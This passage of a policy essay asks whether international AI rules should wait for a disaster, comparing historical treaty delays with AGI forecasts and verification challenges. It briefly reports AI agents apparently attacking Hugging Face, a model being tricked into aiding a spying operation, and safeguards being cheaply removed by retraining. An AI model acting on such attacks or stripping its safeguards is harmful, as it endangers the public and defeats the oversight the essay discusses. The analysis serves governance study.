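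Some of this work has begun. In October 2026 the British government said it would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Twenty countries and the EU had recently signed a statement calling for measures to control the most advanced models, but the United States, China, India and Britain did not sign it.

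Governments could also use preparation as a substitute for rules. They can fund institutes and exercises, tell voters they are dealing with the problem, and still refuse to accept a binding duty when the crisis comes, as they did after Fukushima.

The better response to this objection is that preparation has shortened delays when governments wanted to act, as after Chernobyl and the 2013 sarin attack in Syria. Preparing also costs far less than halting AI development, and people who want a halt can support preparation too. MIRI itself wants officials to be ready to use any warning that does come.

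### The case against early limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that regulation should focus on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. That would leave time to learn from smaller failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some AI rules, but they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make AI, which they see as an ordinary technology, more dangerous. Limiting advanced models to a few approved companies, for example, would concentrate power in those companies and make everyone else depend on a handful of systems. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance through better defences against hacking, and gather evidence to reduce uncertainty.

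The worry about timing predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. Captain Mahan had made the first half of this argument at The Hague in 1899, and the ban on gas shells indeed failed to cover the cylinders the German army used at Ypres.

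AI rules can miss their target in the same way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Legislators chose that number when developers were improving models largely by using more computing power in training. Since late 2024, developers have also got better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, but the threshold doesn't count that computation. The European Commission can revise the number, but a worldwide treaty would be much harder to amend.

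Early rules may also favour the companies that help to write them. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, reports fears that poor regulation would protect the leading firms, slow useful applications and drive research to other countries. It takes these concerns seriously but does not accept them as a reason to have no rules, especially when the developers themselves say AI's consequences could be extraordinary.

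A harder problem for the sceptics is that AI companies hold most of the evidence. If a government needs proof of danger before it can make companies test their systems and report the results, it may never get that proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulation should therefore aim first to produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, since they too want better information.

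Both sides can support mandatory incident reporting. They disagree about binding limits on what companies may build, and much of that dispute is about how quickly AI could become dangerous.

### A disaster in February 2027

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster on 1 February 2027, and governments then take as long to act as they did in three earlier cases. The table compares the resulting dates with OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and with two forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

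| Delay | Rules arrive | Against OpenAI's target, March 2028 | Against Metaculus, October 2032 | Against the expert panel, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as from Chernobyl to two conventions | July 2027 | 8 months before | 5 years before | 23 years before |
| 12 years, as from Hiroshima to the IAEA | February 2039 | 11 years after | 6 years after | 11 years before |
| 23 years, as from Hiroshima to the opening of the NPT | February 2050 | 22 years after | 17 years after | Same year |

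OpenAI gave the 2028 date in *Research acceleration* (2026). The date is a company's goal rather than a neutral forecast, but others expect something similar. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Clark and OpenAI see unpublished research, so their views are worth hearing, but they also gain when investors expect rapid progress.

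In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports later dates for AGI. The median year was 2050 for the institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

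The panel's forecast of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent, half of 80. So even on this slow forecast, a treaty that took 23 years would have about a 40 per cent chance of coming too late. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

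A different approach is to project what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both published doubling times of about four months. If that pace continues, the length in hours *t* months after March 2026 is

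*H*(*t*) = 16 × 2^(*t*/4)

| Date | Projected task length |
|---|---|
| February 2027, the disaster | 108 hours, or nearly 3 working weeks |
| July 2027, after the 5-month delay | 256 hours, or about 6 working weeks |
| July 2028 | 2,048 hours, or about a working year |
| February 2039, after the 12-year delay | About 4 billion working years |

The last row is deliberately absurd. No one can project a four-month doubling over twelve years, so the trend is informative about the first delay and almost useless for the other two. Still, the tasks would become more than twice as long in five months, so a lot could change before even a quick treaty.

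The shorter projections also have limits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so even the starting point is uncertain. The British institute's doubling time was for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time rather than half. Most of the tasks involve software, and a system that can do them may still fail at messier work. Even with a doubling time of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, models would reach a working year in about April 2030, almost nine years before the February 2039 treaty.

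The type of rule matters as much as its date. The rules agreed five months after Chernobyl covered only reporting and assistance. If a treaty on how companies build AI took eight years, as the treaty on nuclear plant safety did, it would come in 2035, after the Metaculus date and fifteen years before the panel's.

Whether AI rules should wait for a disaster therefore depends on the forecast. People who expect automated AI research by 2028 should not count on a treaty written after a disaster, except perhaps a modest one about reporting. Those who find 2050 more believable could accept the 12-year delay with some confidence, but not the 23-year one. The forecasts are about AI's capabilities, though, not about when a catastrophe will happen. AGI might arrive safely, and much weaker AI could do serious harm before then, as the agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests.

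### How well the weapons comparison fits

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She defends the comparison because most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be very similar. A past failure can serve as a warning, and a bold plan from 1946 can make people more willing to consider a bold plan now. Predicting how long an AI treaty would take requires them to be more alike, because the delay depends on who caused the harm and what governments would have to control.

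*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. One difference is who builds the technology. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Ypres and Hiroshima were deliberate attacks by governments at war, while an AI disaster may well be an accident at a company or a crime committed with its product.

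This difference would probably shorten the delay for a rule about reporting accidents. No government would have to defend the event as an act of war, and even the Soviet government asked for a treaty within three weeks of Chernobyl. But it would probably lengthen the delay for limits on AI development. Companies would lobby against them, as the American chemical industry did against the Geneva Protocol, and a government could say it had solved the problem at home, as the United States did after Three Mile Island. If an army used AI in a deliberate attack, the case would be much more like Ypres in 1915, and the other side might copy the weapon before agreeing to ban it.

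Everyone also knew who had released the gas at Ypres and who had bombed Hiroshima. The cause of an AI disaster may be much harder to establish, which would lengthen the delay. If a new disease killed thousands of people, investigators would first have to work out whether somebody had made it, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. They would then have to show that AI had given that person important help. A company's records might prove this, but a careful criminal could avoid leaving such records by using a downloaded model.

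Some AI incidents would be easier to explain. OpenAI took only days to identify its own agents as the probable attackers of Hugging Face. If a company keeps good records and shares them, they could shorten the argument about what happened.

The nature of the material matters most for verification. Building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, and Klyman and Piliero point out that people can also cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. AI also has no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium to separate peaceful models from dangerous ones, since the same model could help one user design a medicine and another a nerve poison. These problems would lengthen the delay before any ban on possessing certain models, and might make such a ban unworkable once a model is public.

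Chips are easier to count than models. Training the most advanced systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times. Two governments could therefore control much of this capacity, which might shorten the talks. But the imbalance gives China a reason to see limits on chips as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan similarly, and AI proposals of this kind will look unfair to rivals, according to a study that Hatz reviews.

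Governments could avoid part of the problem by regulating conduct instead. Klyman and Piliero cite the American and Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how warships could operate near each other without limiting the ships themselves. They suggest adapting its advance warnings of dangerous manoeuvres into notices about AI incidents or the start of very large training runs. Such rules are quicker to agree because they require less inspection, but they would leave companies free to build the systems.

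These differences suggest that governments could agree on reporting AI incidents faster than they agreed on anything after Hiroshima. There is much less reason to expect quick limits on AI development, because disputes over causes and the ease of copying software would add to the usual difficulties.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A disaster can also push governments in an unhelpful direction. If an AI agent managing a bank's payments made a series of bad transfers and other banks stopped lending, the bank might first blame a software update, a minister might suspect foreign hackers, and investors might assume it was an ordinary banking panic. Investigators might not trace the transfers to the agent for months, and by then the government might have passed a law aimed at the wrong cause.

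The greater worry in the MIRI paper is that a correct account of the event could lead to the wrong policy. In its example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must move faster to build a system that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could add that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

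A real company has already made a similar argument. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying operation, then said that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for cyber defence. That may well be true, since defenders need good tools. But if the industry treats every attack with AI as a reason to build stronger AI, it will never slow down in response to one.

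COVID-19 is a less hypothetical example. Some researchers suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, but others strongly disagree. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance of a laboratory escape should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which few scientists do and which has produced little benefit. As of August 2025, most of that research was continuing around the world. The dispute about the virus's origin had also made the subject more political, so a ban may now be harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

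Even when people identify the cause correctly, the rules can be too narrow. Governments respond most easily to the part of a disaster that everyone saw, as when they responded to fallout with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. After an AI cyberattack, governments might agree to protect hospitals and power stations from AI agents without restricting the development of stronger agents. Such a rule would still be worth having, but it could reduce the pressure for broader ones.

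Competition is the biggest reason a disaster might not slow AI down. If an army won a battle quickly with AI, its rivals would probably seek the same system before they sought a treaty, as happened after Ypres and Hiroshima. An accident is less likely to start such a race unless governments blame it on a rival, and Scott Bessent has already blamed AI attacks on Chinese models.

A misread disaster can also help people who want strict rules. MIRI researchers note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq used the attacks as an opportunity to do so. Politicians might use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. The comparison is uncomfortable for supporters of a ban, because a ban that rested on an unrelated accident could lose public support once people noticed, as the Iraq war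 did.

### How long the checks would take to build

Governments that wanted to limit AI development tomorrow would lack some of the tools to verify compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues list several that do not yet exist at scale, such as chips that report how they are used and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large AI projects, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually rely on these, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

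Neither work gives a completion date for the whole system, but the Chatham House paper estimates that binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best". Nuclear inspection is a discouraging precedent, because forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol. Much of that delay was political rather than technical, so AI checks could come faster if governments wanted them.

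Starting work on the checks before a disaster would let verified rules begin sooner only if the checks take longer to build than governments take to agree. Let *T* be the time governments need to agree after a disaster, *V* the time engineers need to build the checks, and *h* the engineers' head start. Verified rules can then begin after *T* or *V* − *h*, whichever is longer. For illustration only, assume that the engineering takes four years and the disaster happens in February 2030.

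| Time governments need to agree | Verified rules begin if engineers start in December 2026 | Verified rules begin if engineers start after the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | December 2030 | February 2034 |
| 12 years | February 2042 | February 2042 |

The early start saves more than three years if governments agree quickly, but nothing if they take twelve years. For a disaster in February 2027, it would save only two months, because little time would be left to prepare. People who expect a crisis very soon therefore have more to gain from rules that need little new technology, such as incident reporting.

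The calculation is probably too pessimistic about slow agreements, because it assumes the tools don't affect the negotiations. Governments often refuse a deal because they cannot safely check compliance. A tool that could check a Chinese data centre without exposing the model's weights might shorten the talks, much as the missile sensor helped with the INF Treaty.
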